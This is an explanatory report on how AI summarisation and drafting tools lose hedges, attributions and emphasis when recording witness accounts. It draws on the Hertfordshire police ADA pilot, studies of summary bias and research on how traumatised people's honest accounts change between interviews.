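"Sam said that Mr Cole had done the same to her" may be the most dangerous version, because it looks properly attributed. A careful reader would ask where the bare assertion came from but would probably accept a sentence with a named source, even though Sam has never spoken to the investigator and the worker may have misunderstood her. "Reportedly" has the opposite fault, since it signals doubt without showing whom to ask.

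Exact attribution also has a drawback for Sam, because it puts on file that she talked about her supervisor, which she may not have expected when she spoke to a colleague. That is a reason to be careful about who sees the record, but rewording the claim as a fact about Mr Cole would not protect her, because the reworded claim would still name her.

### Extraction prompts that drop hedges

General fact-checking tools often remove hedges on purpose. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained language models to make fewer false statements and used another model to extract claims from their answers. For wording such as "may be" or "could be", the extracting model was instructed to give "the factual association", as long as documentation, general consensus or reputable user reports supported it. So "this setting may cause a restart" could become "this setting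 causes a restart".

*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes an Amazon system that drafts answers to technical support questions. To measure the system's accuracy, one model extracts the factual claims from each draft, and other models compare them with an engineer's reply. The extraction prompt excludes "hedging language", such as "this might be" and "possibly". Masoero explains that without such exclusions the model tends to extract subjective statements that nobody can meaningfully verify. The prompt doesn't specify whether to skip a hedged statement or keep it without the hedge.

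Both instructions are reasonable for product documentation. Readers want to know what the software does, and someone can usually find out by running it or asking an engineer. After that, the confidence of whoever answered first hardly matters.

A witness's hedge is part of the evidence, and there may be no better source to consult. Suppose the worker had said "I think it was 3 March", and Mr Cole's leave record shows that he was away that day. An investigator who saw the hedge would ask about 2 and 4 March, but if the software had removed it, the worker would appear to have invented the conversation. Losing a hedge can therefore harm the witness as well as the accused. In "I think he was scared of the audit", deleting "I think" would harm Mr Cole, while deleting the whole sentence would harm the investigation.

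The prompt Chen and colleagues used also excludes personal experiences, which would rule out nearly everything the worker said. Neither prompt was meant for testimony, but a developer in a hurry may well start from one like these.

### How much qualification AI summaries lose

The best-known measurements come from science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a finding:

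- It drops the number or the particular group, so that a result about some patients becomes a statement about patients in general.
- It changes the past tense to the present.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

A broad conclusion of this kind appeared in 20 of the 100 medical abstracts, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 89 of LLaMA 3.3's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Across different prompts, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 added 26 to 73 broad conclusions per 100 abstracts. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For full articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those experts had written for other doctors.

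The measure is somewhat crude because it counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which many readers would consider harmless. These models are also old now.

The equivalent error with testimony would be to turn "Mr Cole told me to change the dates on two inspection forms" into "Mr Cole tells staff to change dates". But evidence from science summaries applies to testimony only by analogy. Scientists want to generalise, and the models were trained on a great deal of science journalism that does so, while a witness describes particular events. The 73% figure therefore shouldn't be used as an error rate for witness statements.

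A newer study, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether paraphrasing changes how certain a sentence sounds. Five models rewrote single sentences, and another model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain. Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of scientific findings and 24% to 38% of sentences from radiology reports. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. One paraphrase presented lung disease as the explanation for what a scan showed, where the report had offered it as a possible explanation.

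Radiology is probably the better comparison with testimony, because each sentence describes one patient rather than the world in general. Larger models didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 19% of radiology sentences, and Claude Opus 4.7 changed 27%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, which is worrying for an account that passes through notes, a statement, a summary and a report. Instructions to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing unsupported reduced changes to scientific findings only from 50.6% to 40.1%, though increases and decreases in certainty were then roughly balanced.

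These rates should be treated as approximate for two reasons. The human volunteers who checked the method often disagreed about which of two sentences was more certain. And when models rewrote whole radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of the sentences changed in certainty, although Belem and colleagues had validated that measurement less thoroughly.

### Tests on reported speech

News is closer to testimony, because it often reports what one person says another person did. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic summarise 2,000 news articles at about half their length. One error they looked for was dropping an attribution such as "police said" and stating the claim as fact. On average, the models acting as judges found this error in 44.9% of summaries. But some judges were much stricter than others (the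 standard deviation was 24.5 percentage points), so the result shows that the error is common but not how common.

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports the same problem in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM about documents on the proposed American ban of TikTok. One answer presented a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as undisputed. Other answers used phrases like "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way. The study covered only 40 answers, checked by one person, and gives no separate rate for lost attribution.

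AI systems may be especially likely to lose the indication of how well supported a claim is when the claim comes from informal speech. Kwon cites an earlier analysis of the notes that AI systems store for later use, in which 55% of notes from hearsay in conversation lost this indication, compared with 7% of notes from business email.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) compares full transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos with summaries of them. Conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "I feel that" were rarer in the summaries, but so were words that express certainty, so the summaries weren't simply more assertive. A model that judged whether the videos were misleading missed one of the 64 misleading ones when it read full transcripts and 32 when it read summaries. The lost hedges may not be the reason,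 since the summaries also lost emotion and references to time. When software instead copied out relevant sentences word for word, the rate of hedges fell by less than one per thousand words and the model missed nine misleading videos.

Tests on witness interviews would be more useful than any of these. *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (2026) introduces a collection of witness testimony with expert summaries, which could be a good starting point.

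### A minimal record for each claim

A record that keeps attribution and certainty needs at least six fields: the exact words, the speaker, the basis of knowledge, the certainty, the time and the source span. Here they are for three claims from the worker's account.

| Field | Sam told the worker about Mr Cole | Mr Cole did "the same" to Sam | Mr Cole was scared of the audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
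| Exact words | "Sam told me he had done the same to her." | "Sam told me he had done the same to her." | "I think he was scared of the audit." |
| Speaker | The worker | Sam, as the worker reports her | The worker |
| Basis of knowledge | Heard it from Sam | Not yet known, ask Sam | Inferred, reasons not given |
| Certainty | No hedge | No hedge in the worker's report | "I think" |
| Time | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
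| Source span | Sentence 4 | Sentences 1, 2 and 4 | Sentence 3 |

"Not stated" is a useful entry because it gives the investigator a question to ask. A model that has to fill every field will probably guess. In one test by Jiao and colleagues, five of twelve models labelled some second-hand reports as first-hand. The time field should hold the date of the event, with the interview date at the top of the record.

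The certainty field should contain the witness's own words rather than a percentage or a label such as "low", because people disagree about how certain a sentence sounds and a hedge doesn't always express doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that speakers also hedge to be polite, especially with someone of higher status, and when the consequences are serious. A worker who accuses a supervisor may have both reasons to say "I think". The investigator can ask, "Are you unsure, or is that just how you'd put it?"

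Details about source and certainty also survive later rewriting better in separate fields than in phrases inside a sentence. Kwon invented 60 claims and wrote each in two forms, one with the source and certainty in labelled fields and one with them in brackets after the claim. A model then had to summarize each claim together with seven other notes in 25 words or fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification 30% of the time with fields and 14% with brackets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it 56% and 41% of the time. Making the bracketed text longer didn't help. Few investigators would shorten a file that drastically, so the direction of the result matters more than the percentages.

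Jiao and colleagues found a much larger effect. They gave models five web pages that all repeated one claim from a single weak source. When they asked GPT-4o directly about the sourcing, it judged 97 of 100 such cases correctly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 final answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict as a label reduced that number to three.

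Some newer models are better at detecting a shared source without help. GPT-5.5 and three Claude models presented the weak claims as established in at most 2% of cases. However, the weak source often contained signs that it was unreliable, such as an admission of guessing. When every page had the same neutral wording and only the citations revealed the shared source, Claude Haiku and Sonnet accepted most of the claims. Office rumours don't usually include such an admission, so the speaker field is still worth filling in.

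Kwon also found that fields worked least well for claims whose sources disagreed, because two attributions had to share one field. Mr Cole's denial should therefore have its own record, linked to the worker's claim, with his exact words and his basis for them.

### What reporting verbs imply

Putting "alleges" or "claims" in front of every sentence may protect Mr Cole at the worker's expense. *Towards an Inferential Lexicon of Event Selecting Predicates for French* explains that reporting verbs indicate how committed the speaker and the writer each are to a statement. "Admitted" suggests that the writer accepts the statement, and "claimed" often suggests that the writer doubts it. If a report says that the worker "claims" and Mr Cole "explains", readers will guess whom the investigator believes before they reach any evidence. Twenty uses of "alleges" in a row could have a similar effect,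 even if each one is accurate.

This objection is a good reason to avoid those verbs but only a weak reason to drop attribution. "Said" identifies the speaker and implies little else, and the investigator can use it for both sides. "Allegation" can stay in the list of matters under investigation, where it has a defined meaning and applies to every entry.

Another solution is to write "This is the worker's account" once and then tell the story without reporting verbs. This is easier to read and makes the story sound like an account rather than a series of accusations, but it works only if people read the whole passage. If someone copies one sentence into an email, or a model summarises the file, the heading is lost and "Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts because of the refusal" reads as a statement by the employer. The narrative can therefore rely on a heading, but each entry in the claim record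 should name its speaker.

Some readers may still believe "the worker said he cut my shifts" a little less than "he cut my shifts", and they are right to until somebody has checked the rota.

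## Omission, addition and rewording in AI summaries and statements

A summary can change much more of an account than a missing hedge does. The changes to look for are omission, addition, rewording and shifted emphasis. The table gives an example of each from imaginary summaries of the worker's account.

| Change | Meaning | Example | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | The summary leaves out something the person said | "The worker refused an instruction and then lost shifts." | Nobody learns that the instruction concerned inspection forms |
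| Addition | The summary includes something the person didn't say | "Mr Cole emailed the worker on 3 March about changing the dates on two forms." | The investigator looks for an email, finds none and doubts the worker |
| Rewording | The summary puts what the person said into different words | "Mr Cole told the worker to falsify two inspection forms." | Mr Cole faces a more serious accusation than the worker made |
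| Shifted emphasis | The summary gives part of the account more or less prominence than the person did | "The worker feels threatened by Mr Cole, and also mentions a request about some dates." | The investigator treats the complaint as a clash of personalities |

The categories overlap. "Falsify" is a rewording, but it also adds the claim that the new dates were wrong. The label matters less than how a reader could notice the change. A reader can find an addition by looking for each of the summary's statements in the account, but finding an omission requires checking every part of the account against the summary, which is the work that the summary was supposed to save.

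### How true sentences can mislead

Every sentence in this summary follows from what the worker said: "The worker felt threatened whenever Mr Cole closed his office door. The worker thinks that he was scared of an audit. Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts." But someone who read only the summary would probably picture a nervous employee and a stressed manager. It omits the instruction and the refusal, and it puts the feeling of threat first, although the worker mentioned it last.

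People generally assume that whoever wrote a summary read the whole text and kept what mattered, so when a summary doesn't mention something, they take that as a sign that the text contained nothing important about it.

An omission can even reverse the meaning of what remains. Suppose the worker had added, "To be fair, he cut everyone's shifts that month." The summary "Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts after the refusal" would still be true, but would leave out the best evidence in his favour.

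People also find it hard to agree on whether a summary is complete. In *Adapting Abstractive Summarization to Court Examinations in a Zero-Shot Setting*, Epps, Njoo and colleagues used an older model to summarise 59 examinations of witnesses from American trials. Two people judged whether each summary was entirely faithful and whether it contained every essential event. When the model worked from unaltered transcripts, the two people's agreement was 0.69 on faithfulness but only 0.31 on completeness, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was also lower on completeness than on faithfulness for each of the three other transcript formats the researchers tried. This is probably because deciding which events are essential requires a view of what the case is about.

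Sometimes the person writing the prompt chooses what the statement emphasises. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes an English case in which a man had pleaded guilty to offences including grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade. Before sentencing, a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of the victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", with a focus on the knife offence. A victim personal statement describes the effects of a crime, and a judge may take it into account. The officer also quoted the sentencing guideline and told the model to aim for the highest sentence and make the reader weep. The man received 44 months, and he cited the statement as one of his grounds for seeking to appeal.

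The statement was supposed to be the victim's own account, and it drew on what the victim had said in the interview. Even if it had contained nothing else, the officer's aims would have determined what it included and how strongly it stated each point. An instruction such as "summarise this complaint" has no such motive behind it, but it leaves the model to choose what to emphasise, and the prompt doesn't show the reasons for that choice.

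### The Hertfordshire trial

The most detailed public test of AI-written witness statements comes from Hertfordshire, where the police handle less urgent reports of domestic abuse by video call. An officer interviews the victim, and a tool called the Anathem Digital Assistant (ADA) transcribes the audio. After the interview, ADA drafts a witness statement, a risk assessment and a summary for the next officer. Drafting the statement takes two or three minutes. The officer then corrects the draft and agrees a final version with the witness, who signs it electronically.

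A witness statement in England should be in the witness's own words and describe what they saw, heard and felt. If the suspect swore, the statement should include the swear words. An early version of ADA replaced them with asterisks, but its developers soon fixed this.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, interviewed people involved in the trial, including three officers who had used ADA, and analysed the statements and the force's workload figures. They compared 14 statements by ADA with 8 that officers had written unaided. All came from test transcripts or closed cases, because the force had paused the project by then. They published scores for both versions of the same interview in only two cases, so some of the differences below may come from the interviews rather than from whether ADA or an officer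 wrote the statement.

| Average per statement | ADA | Officers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words per sentence | 18.7 | 26.8 |
| Letters per word | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier, plain English is 60 to 70) | 53.1 | 63.1 |
| Grammatical errors | 3.9 | 8.8 |

ADA's sentences were shorter and more correct than the officers', but its longer words made the statements harder to read. A program that classifies writing styles labelled ADA's statements "academic prose" six times as often as the officers', and never labelled them as conversation. ADA's statements also contained denser information and read more like free-standing facts than an account of a particular situation.

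A statement's style matters because the witness may have to give evidence in person. One officer remembered ADA using the word "insidious", which the witness had not said. Officers feared that even an accurate statement could lose credibility if the witness sounded quite different in court.

The officers' statements varied more than the AI-drafted ones on nearly every measure. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expect such tools to produce fewer bad statements and fewer excellent ones. That could help a force with many weak writers but disadvantage a victim who would otherwise have got the best officer on the team.

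### What ADA invented and what it missed

The users logged errors. In one draft, ADA described a woman as having "average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her. It gave a man "a known history of violence" that nobody had mentioned in the interview. It dated a threat to "approximately two weeks ago, around 18:00" when the witness had given no time. In another draft, it added that the weather had been clear and that there were "no obstructions to my view".

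The added detail about the view may be the most dangerous of these, because courts ask about the view when they decide whether an eyewitness could have seen what they describe. A model might produce this detail because witness statements often mention the light and the view. Such additions make a statement look more thorough, which is probably why a busy officer would miss them.

The log contains examples but no error rate, so it isn't known how many drafts had invented details. These inventions became rarer as the developers improved ADA, although some early fixes caused new errors elsewhere. Omissions seem to have been the more persistent problem. ADA sometimes missed facts needed to prove an offence, especially in complicated cases with many people and places. It also included everyone the victim had mentioned, even people who had nothing to do with the crime, such as a new partner. Officers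 complained that it grouped similar offences, so its drafts jumped around in time.

Some omissions happened because ADA worked only from audio. It could not include a bruise unless somebody mentioned it, so officers learned to say things like "I can see you've got a bruise." They could also add a witness's visible distress to the draft by hand.

One officer began asking questions in the order of the finished statement, which reduced the editing afterwards. Colleagues worried that this would make interviews robotic and lead victims to disclose less. If they are right, a tool can cause omissions before it has written anything, and comparing the draft with the recording won't reveal them, because the victim never said the missing part.

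### Whether it saved time

Calls and paperwork took longer with version 1 of ADA, according to the force's own figures. When a call led to an investigation, the call lasted 6 minutes longer and the paperwork took 48 minutes longer. For other calls, the increases were 2 and 12 minutes. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird put the average at 18.5 extra minutes per incident, or between 43 and 67 minutes per shift. By contrast, DESIblitz, an online magazine, said ADA was supposed to save each officer an hour a day.

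These figures come from a few incidents in which officers were still learning to use an unfinished product. The calls may also have been longer because the interviews were more careful. Most of the officers who had used ADA thought it sped up statement writing, and one with dyslexia described a "huge" time saving. Another said editing a disjointed draft took longer than writing the statement from scratch. Several liked being able to look at the victim instead of typing.

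Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also found that officers had begun to check statements a second time before handing over the file, a step that was not in the official process. This extra check and the work of disclosing drafts have to be counted against any saving at the interview. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird concluded that version 1 had not proved the idea.

### After version 1

Version 2 was ready for its first trials in March 2025. Officers had asked for a page where they could confirm the people, places and times before ADA drafted anything, and for a way to match passages in the transcript to each point needed to prove the offence. Both requests seem sensible, because they would put the officer's judgement before the drafting. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* says version 2 should improve the output, but nobody appears to have published an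 evaluation of it. News Minimalist's *Police pilot AI tool for victim statements faces criticism from rape survivor*, which summarises a newspaper story, says the trial would resume with serious crime.

National policy has since moved in two directions. *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported in June that police in England and Wales had paused the use of AI in court statements because of concerns about accuracy. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026) adds that the instruction to pause covers some uses of generative AI in criminal justice and followed concerns about commercial systems. *New AI centre to free up frontline time*, a release from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), announces a tool that prepares and checks case files, with pilots before a national rollout in 2027.

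The results for version 1 are therefore a weak guide to what a current model would write. But they are the best public evidence on British witness statements, and police forces that have tested something better have not published their results.

### Two versions of an emergency call

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird print extracts from two statements based on the same interview, with identifying details changed. A man referred to as John had taken tablets, and the witness had called 999.

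| Detail | ADA's version | Officer's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The call | John "took the phone from my hand and disconnected the call" | John "knocked the phone out of my hand" |
| Date of the call | "a particular Saturday night" | Saturday 17 February 2024 |
| Before the tablets | John had threatened suicide when confronted about money | Not in the extract |
| A separate assault | John attempted to strangle the witness, then stopped "of his own accord" | John put his hands around the witness's neck but "didn't squeeze" |
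| What led to the assault | John was angry that the witness had locked their phone | The witness said they were leaving and refused to give John money |

Taking a phone and ending the call is a deliberate act that stops someone from getting help. Knocking it away could be deliberate or an accident in a struggle, and it leaves open whether the call ended. The difference in the assault is just as important because non-fatal strangulation has been a separate offence in England and Wales since 2022, so a prosecutor would want to know whether John applied any pressure.

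ADA's differences from the officer's version are not necessarily errors. The officer's text sounds more like a person talking and gives the date, but the officer also turned an interview into a statement, choosing what to keep and how to put it. The witness may have said "he grabbed it off me and hung up", which the officer remembered as a knock. Or the witness may have said "he knocked it and it cut off", and ADA turned an accident into a deliberate act. ADA may have added the suicide threat, or the officer may have left it out of this passage.

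The extracts are good evidence that the two methods produce different accounts, but weak evidence about which account was more accurate. Only the recording or an accurate transcript could settle that, and the evaluation includes neither.

### How officers turned interviews into reports before AI

Researchers were studying this kind of rewriting long before language models. *Story generations* (Jonsson and Linell, 1991) compared the stories that emerge in police interrogations about fraud, theft and shoplifting with those in the written reports. In the interrogation, the suspect's story comes out through questions and answers, while the report has to present it as a written account for people who weren't there.

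Suppose an investigator asks, "Was he worried about the audit?" and the worker replies, "I think he was scared of it, yes." The note might read "I think he was scared of the audit." This is close to the worker's wording, but without the question, a reader can't tell that the investigator raised the audit first. The reader would probably give the sentence too much weight, because the worker seems to have volunteered it.

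Van Charldorp (2014), in *What happened?*, compared 11 interrogations with their police records. The written stories were more factual, detailed and precise than the spoken ones, and made actions sound more intentional. A similar change to the worker's account would turn "after that he cut my shifts" into "Mr Cole then decided to reduce my shifts." The cut might have been Mr Cole's decision, but the worker didn't say it was.

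Part of the reason, according to Komter, is that Dutch officers usually type the record during the interrogation, and they must do justice to the suspect's story while producing an official document that later readers can use as evidence. The additions that Milne and colleagues found in English statements suggest that officers elsewhere don't manage this perfectly either.

So a model that makes an account more formal and precise is doing something officers already did, which weakens the argument for rejecting AI drafts because they reword the witness's account. The two still aren't equivalent, because an officer in the room can ask what the witness meant and ADA could not. But a tool that works from audio needs a recording, and anyone who keeps it can check both kinds of draft against it and catch shared errors that comparing only the drafts would miss.

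### Whose contributions a summary misrepresents

An investigator often has to summarise several accounts together, and a model may represent some people better than others. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation*, tested this on 93 European Parliament debates containing 2,976 speeches by 719 politicians. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Phi-4.

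Each model first condensed every speech into a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and a few quotations. It then combined these notes into a summary of the whole debate. To measure how much of each speech the summary kept, the researchers gave only the summary to a different model, Qwen3, and asked it to reconstruct what a given speaker had said. They then scored how close the reconstruction was in meaning to the original notes on that speech. If the summary attributed one speaker's argument to another, the reconstructions for both speakers should score badly, whereas most measures of summary quality barely penalise that error.

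Claude and GPT-4.1 represented early speakers more accurately than later ones. The two smaller models did best with speakers near the end and omitted many in the middle. Earlier research on long texts had found similar position bias, but it is more troubling when it causes some people to be misrepresented or left out.

Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" was not a reliable solution. It raised GPT-4.1's average score from 0.25 to 0.31 but had no real effect on the smaller models. With Claude, it mostly helped early speakers, who were already doing best.

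It worked better to have the model summarise all the positions, all the arguments and so on separately before combining them. For Mistral, the researchers' equations imply that the score for a speaker halfway through a debate rose from about 0.08 to 0.14. For Claude, however, the gap between the first speaker and one in the middle narrowed mainly because the first speaker's score fell from about 0.33 to 0.26, while the middle speaker's stayed close to 0.20. Equal scores can mean that everyone is represented equally badly, so a test for bias should report the scores themselves as well as the gap between them.

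Claude's summaries also represented members of The Left more faithfully than members of other groups, particularly the right-wing Identity and Democracy group, even after the researchers accounted for speaking order. The researchers don't know why. They measured only what was lost after the first step, so the score would not show whether a model had misunderstood a speech when it wrote the notes.

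These models are no longer current, and newer ones may treat statements more evenly wherever they appear. But an investigator who uploads a bundle of statements should still check whether their order affects the summary. If the file runs from the worker's complaint through six colleagues to Mr Cole's reply, a model with Claude's bias might represent him less accurately than the worker, and one with Mistral's might miss Sam's statement in the middle. The investigator can check this in a few minutes by reversing the order and comparing the two summaries.

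### The same care record for a man and a woman

Emphasis can also depend on who the text is about. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people from a London council and made a male and a female version of each, meant to differ only in gender. Rickman excluded records that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Llama 3 (Meta, 2024), Gemma (Google, 2024), BART (2019) and T5 (2019) each summarised every version at six lengths.

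Gemma had the largest differences. Its summaries of the male versions contained roughly 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health. The table lists some of the individual words.

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Male versions | Female versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "disabled" | 18 | 1 |
| "unable" | 373 | 276 |
| "complex" | 167 | 105 |
| "despite" | 478 | 753 |

Gemma might describe a man as having a "complex medical history" and a woman whose case was otherwise identical as living in a town house. In another pair of summaries, the man had received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". The summaries more often described women as managing well "despite" their problems.

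Both versions of the hospital record are accurate, but the female one leaves out the diagnoses. To find out whether Gemma was omitting facts about women or inventing them about men, Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms missing from the original records. The four models together invented only 18 diagnoses in about 1.6 million opportunities. The differences therefore came mainly from omission, and a checker that looked only for unsupported statements would have found almost nothing wrong.

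Councils allocate care by need, so a woman whose summary plays down her illnesses might wait longer or get less help. Rickman didn't test whether care managers decide differently after reading such summaries, and an in-person assessment might correct the impression.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women on any measure. Bias of this kind is therefore avoidable, though Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it worked from Wikipedia content. An organisation therefore has to test its model on its own kind of text. For workplace complaints, it could swap the gender of the worker or Mr Cole and look for changes in what the summary includes. Searching for a list of words would catch only some of these changes, so someone should also read a sample of the paired summaries.

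### How one detail can change a case

Calder and colleagues trace how such errors could affect a criminal case in England and Wales. They reason from how the system works and don't estimate how often each problem occurs. The table applies their reasoning to two details from the Hertfordshire trial. In the first column, ADA's invented "no obstructions to my view" stays in the statement. The second column uses a hypothetical draft that says John pinned the witness down but omits his hands around the witness's neck.

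| Stage | An added detail: the clear view | A missing detail: the hands around the neck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charging | The identification looks stronger, so a prosecutor charges someone in a case that should have ended | The prosecutor chooses a less serious offence, or none |
| Advice on plea | The defence lawyer overestimates the evidence and advises a guilty plea | The lawyer underestimates the evidence and advises a trial |
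| Cross-examination | The witness says that a van was in the way, and the barrister reads out the signed statement | The witness mentions the neck for the first time, and the barrister suggests that they have made it up |
| Sentencing | The court may punish the wrong person | The sentence is too light for what John did |

In both columns, the defence barrister is fulfilling a duty to promote their client's case within the law. The jury may then doubt the witness on other points, even though the software made the mistake.

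Rewording can cause trouble in court even when it leaves the facts unchanged. Police officers who attend the same incident often write similar statements already. If a model rewrites them all in its own style, they may become nearly identical. Calder and colleagues warn that a barrister could then suggest the officers colluded.

One real example comes from police intelligence rather than witness statements. In 2025, Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters were banned from a football match, and some of the intelligence behind the decision was later found to be wrong. The chief constable of West Midlands Police wrote that an error about a match between West Ham and Maccabi had come from Microsoft Copilot. The force, including its leadership, had previously believed that the error came from a Google search.

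At a trial, the witness has a chance to correct the statement in public. But 73% of cases in the magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea, according to official figures that Calder and colleagues cite. After a guilty plea, the prosecution may rely on a case summary at sentencing. If an invented detail in the statement has been copied into that summary, it can affect the sentence without anyone having asked the witness about it.

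## Accounts given by vulnerable people

A record can harm someone even when every entry is correct. Suppose the worker complains about Mr Cole on 9 June, and the investigator asks why the complaint is so late. The worker says, "My visa depends on this job, so I kept my head down. By June I was on twelve hours and couldn't pay the rent, so I had nothing left to lose." An AI tool puts this on a form as "Incident: 3 March. Report: 9 June. Delay: 14 weeks. Reason for reporting: loss of income."

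Flattening is the loss of voice, sequence, emotion, uncertainty or cultural meaning when someone puts an account into a standard form. One worker described being afraid to speak until silence no longer protected anything. From the flattened version, many readers would picture someone who saw nothing wrong until their pay fell.

Checking each entry against the recording won't reveal flattening, as it would an ordinary error, because each entry is accurate. Adding the missing fact that the worker has a visa wouldn't help much, since the explanation depends on how the facts connect. The lost material often shows why a person spoke, delayed, hesitated or changed a detail, and readers rely on those reasons to judge whether the person is honest.

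Reducing an account to a form does no harm when the reader is a payroll clerk who only needs the date, but it is risky when the form replaces the account for someone who is judging the speaker. The risk is greatest for people whose memory, speech or circumstances make a true account look odd.

### How much honest accounts change

Officials often check whether a person's account changes from one telling to the next. *Untested assumptions*, a review of psychological research on legal decisions, cites a study of staff at the Swedish Migration Board. Their most common rule of thumb was to look for contradictions between accounts of persecution given on different occasions.

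Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002), in *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, tested the assumption behind this rule on people with no obvious reason to lie. The 39 refugees who completed the study, 27 from Kosovo and 12 from Bosnia, had come to Britain under group programmes, so their right to stay had never depended on their stories. A psychologist interviewed each of them twice through an interpreter, three to 32 weeks apart. Both times, they answered the same 15 questions about a traumatic event and a similar set about a non-traumatic one. They also rated each detail as central or peripheral to the experience.

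Everyone's account changed between the first interview and the second. The researchers divided the number of new or altered details by the number of details in the first interview, and the average was 0.32. At that rate, someone who gave 50 details in the first interview would have 16 discrepancies in the second. Individual rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.65.

Peripheral details changed more often than central ones. Among people with many symptoms of post-traumatic stress, accounts had more discrepancies when the gap between interviews was longer (a correlation of 0.70), but people with few symptoms did not show this pattern. An asylum applicant may wait months or years between a first interview and an appeal. Herlihy and colleagues therefore warn that a system that treats discrepancies as a sign of lying becomes more likely to reject traumatised people the longer it makes them wait.

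The finding about delay is less certain than the finding that accounts change. The researchers hadn't planned to test it, and the Bosnians had waited 159 days on average and the Kosovans 29, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The study also had no comparison group of people inventing a story, so while it shows that honest people's accounts change a good deal, it doesn't show whether liars' accounts change more.

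The researchers suggest some reasons for the changes. Several participants had lived through similar events many times and may have described a different one at the second interview, or mixed two together. One man said that military police "slapped" his group around, and later said that the police had beaten them badly. His mood may have affected how he judged the same event, although an interpreter's choice of words could presumably produce the same difference.

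### Late details and confused timelines

People may mention the most serious event last. *Refugee blues*, a review of refugee mental health, describes research on Home Office interviews in which people with a history of sexual violence reported more difficulty disclosing personal information. They were also more likely to dissociate (feel cut off from what was happening) and scored higher on shame. In *The texture of narrative dilemmas*, British professionals who work with asylum seekers said some clients revealed traumatic events only as trust grew, or once they had permission to stay. The professionals saw this partly as a way for people to regain the control that abuse had taken from them.

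People can recount events yet be unreliable about when they happened. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers* reviews reports that clinicians wrote for asylum cases. One concerns a 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo who described her experiences almost as one continuous event lasting a few months, while her affidavit spread them over several years. Software that builds a timeline would be right that the two versions differ, and would report the difference as a serious conflict.

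Depression can also make true accounts vague. *Untested assumptions* describes higher levels of "overgeneral memory" among asylum seekers with depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Such a person might say "they used to come at night" but be unable to describe one particular night. An extractor that keeps only specific, verifiable content would return very little from this account, and a reader might mistake the short list for evasion.

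### What an inconsistency list would show

None of this research involved AI, but a tool that compared each refugee's two interviews and flagged anyone with at least one discrepancy would have flagged all 39. Counting the discrepancies would hardly be better, because people who say more give more details that can change between interviews.

Here are four changes that such a tool might find if the worker gave a second interview six weeks after the first.

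| First interview | Second interview | Kind of change | What the investigator could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "On 3 March" | "The 3rd or the 4th" | Less precise | Check both dates |
| Nothing about the door on 3 March | "He'd shut the door" | New detail | Find out what question prompted it, and who was nearby |
| "Two inspection forms" | "Two or three forms" | Less certain | Look at the forms |
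| "I refused" | "I changed one of them" | Contradiction | Read both versions to the worker and ask for an explanation |

Summarizing this table as "four inconsistencies found" would be accurate but very misleading. The first three changes are what one would expect from an honest person after six weeks. The fourth affects the whole complaint, since Mr Cole can hardly have punished a refusal that didn't happen. Even the fourth may have an innocent explanation. For example, the worker may have changed one form before understanding what the request meant, then refused to touch the other.

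So hiding inconsistencies would be the wrong response to the research on trauma. *Just Tell Us What Happened to You* (Herlihy, Jobson and Turner, 2012), a review broadly sympathetic to asylum seekers, acknowledges that some people have a motive to lie about traumatic experiences. Mr Cole is also entitled to an explanation if the story about him changes.

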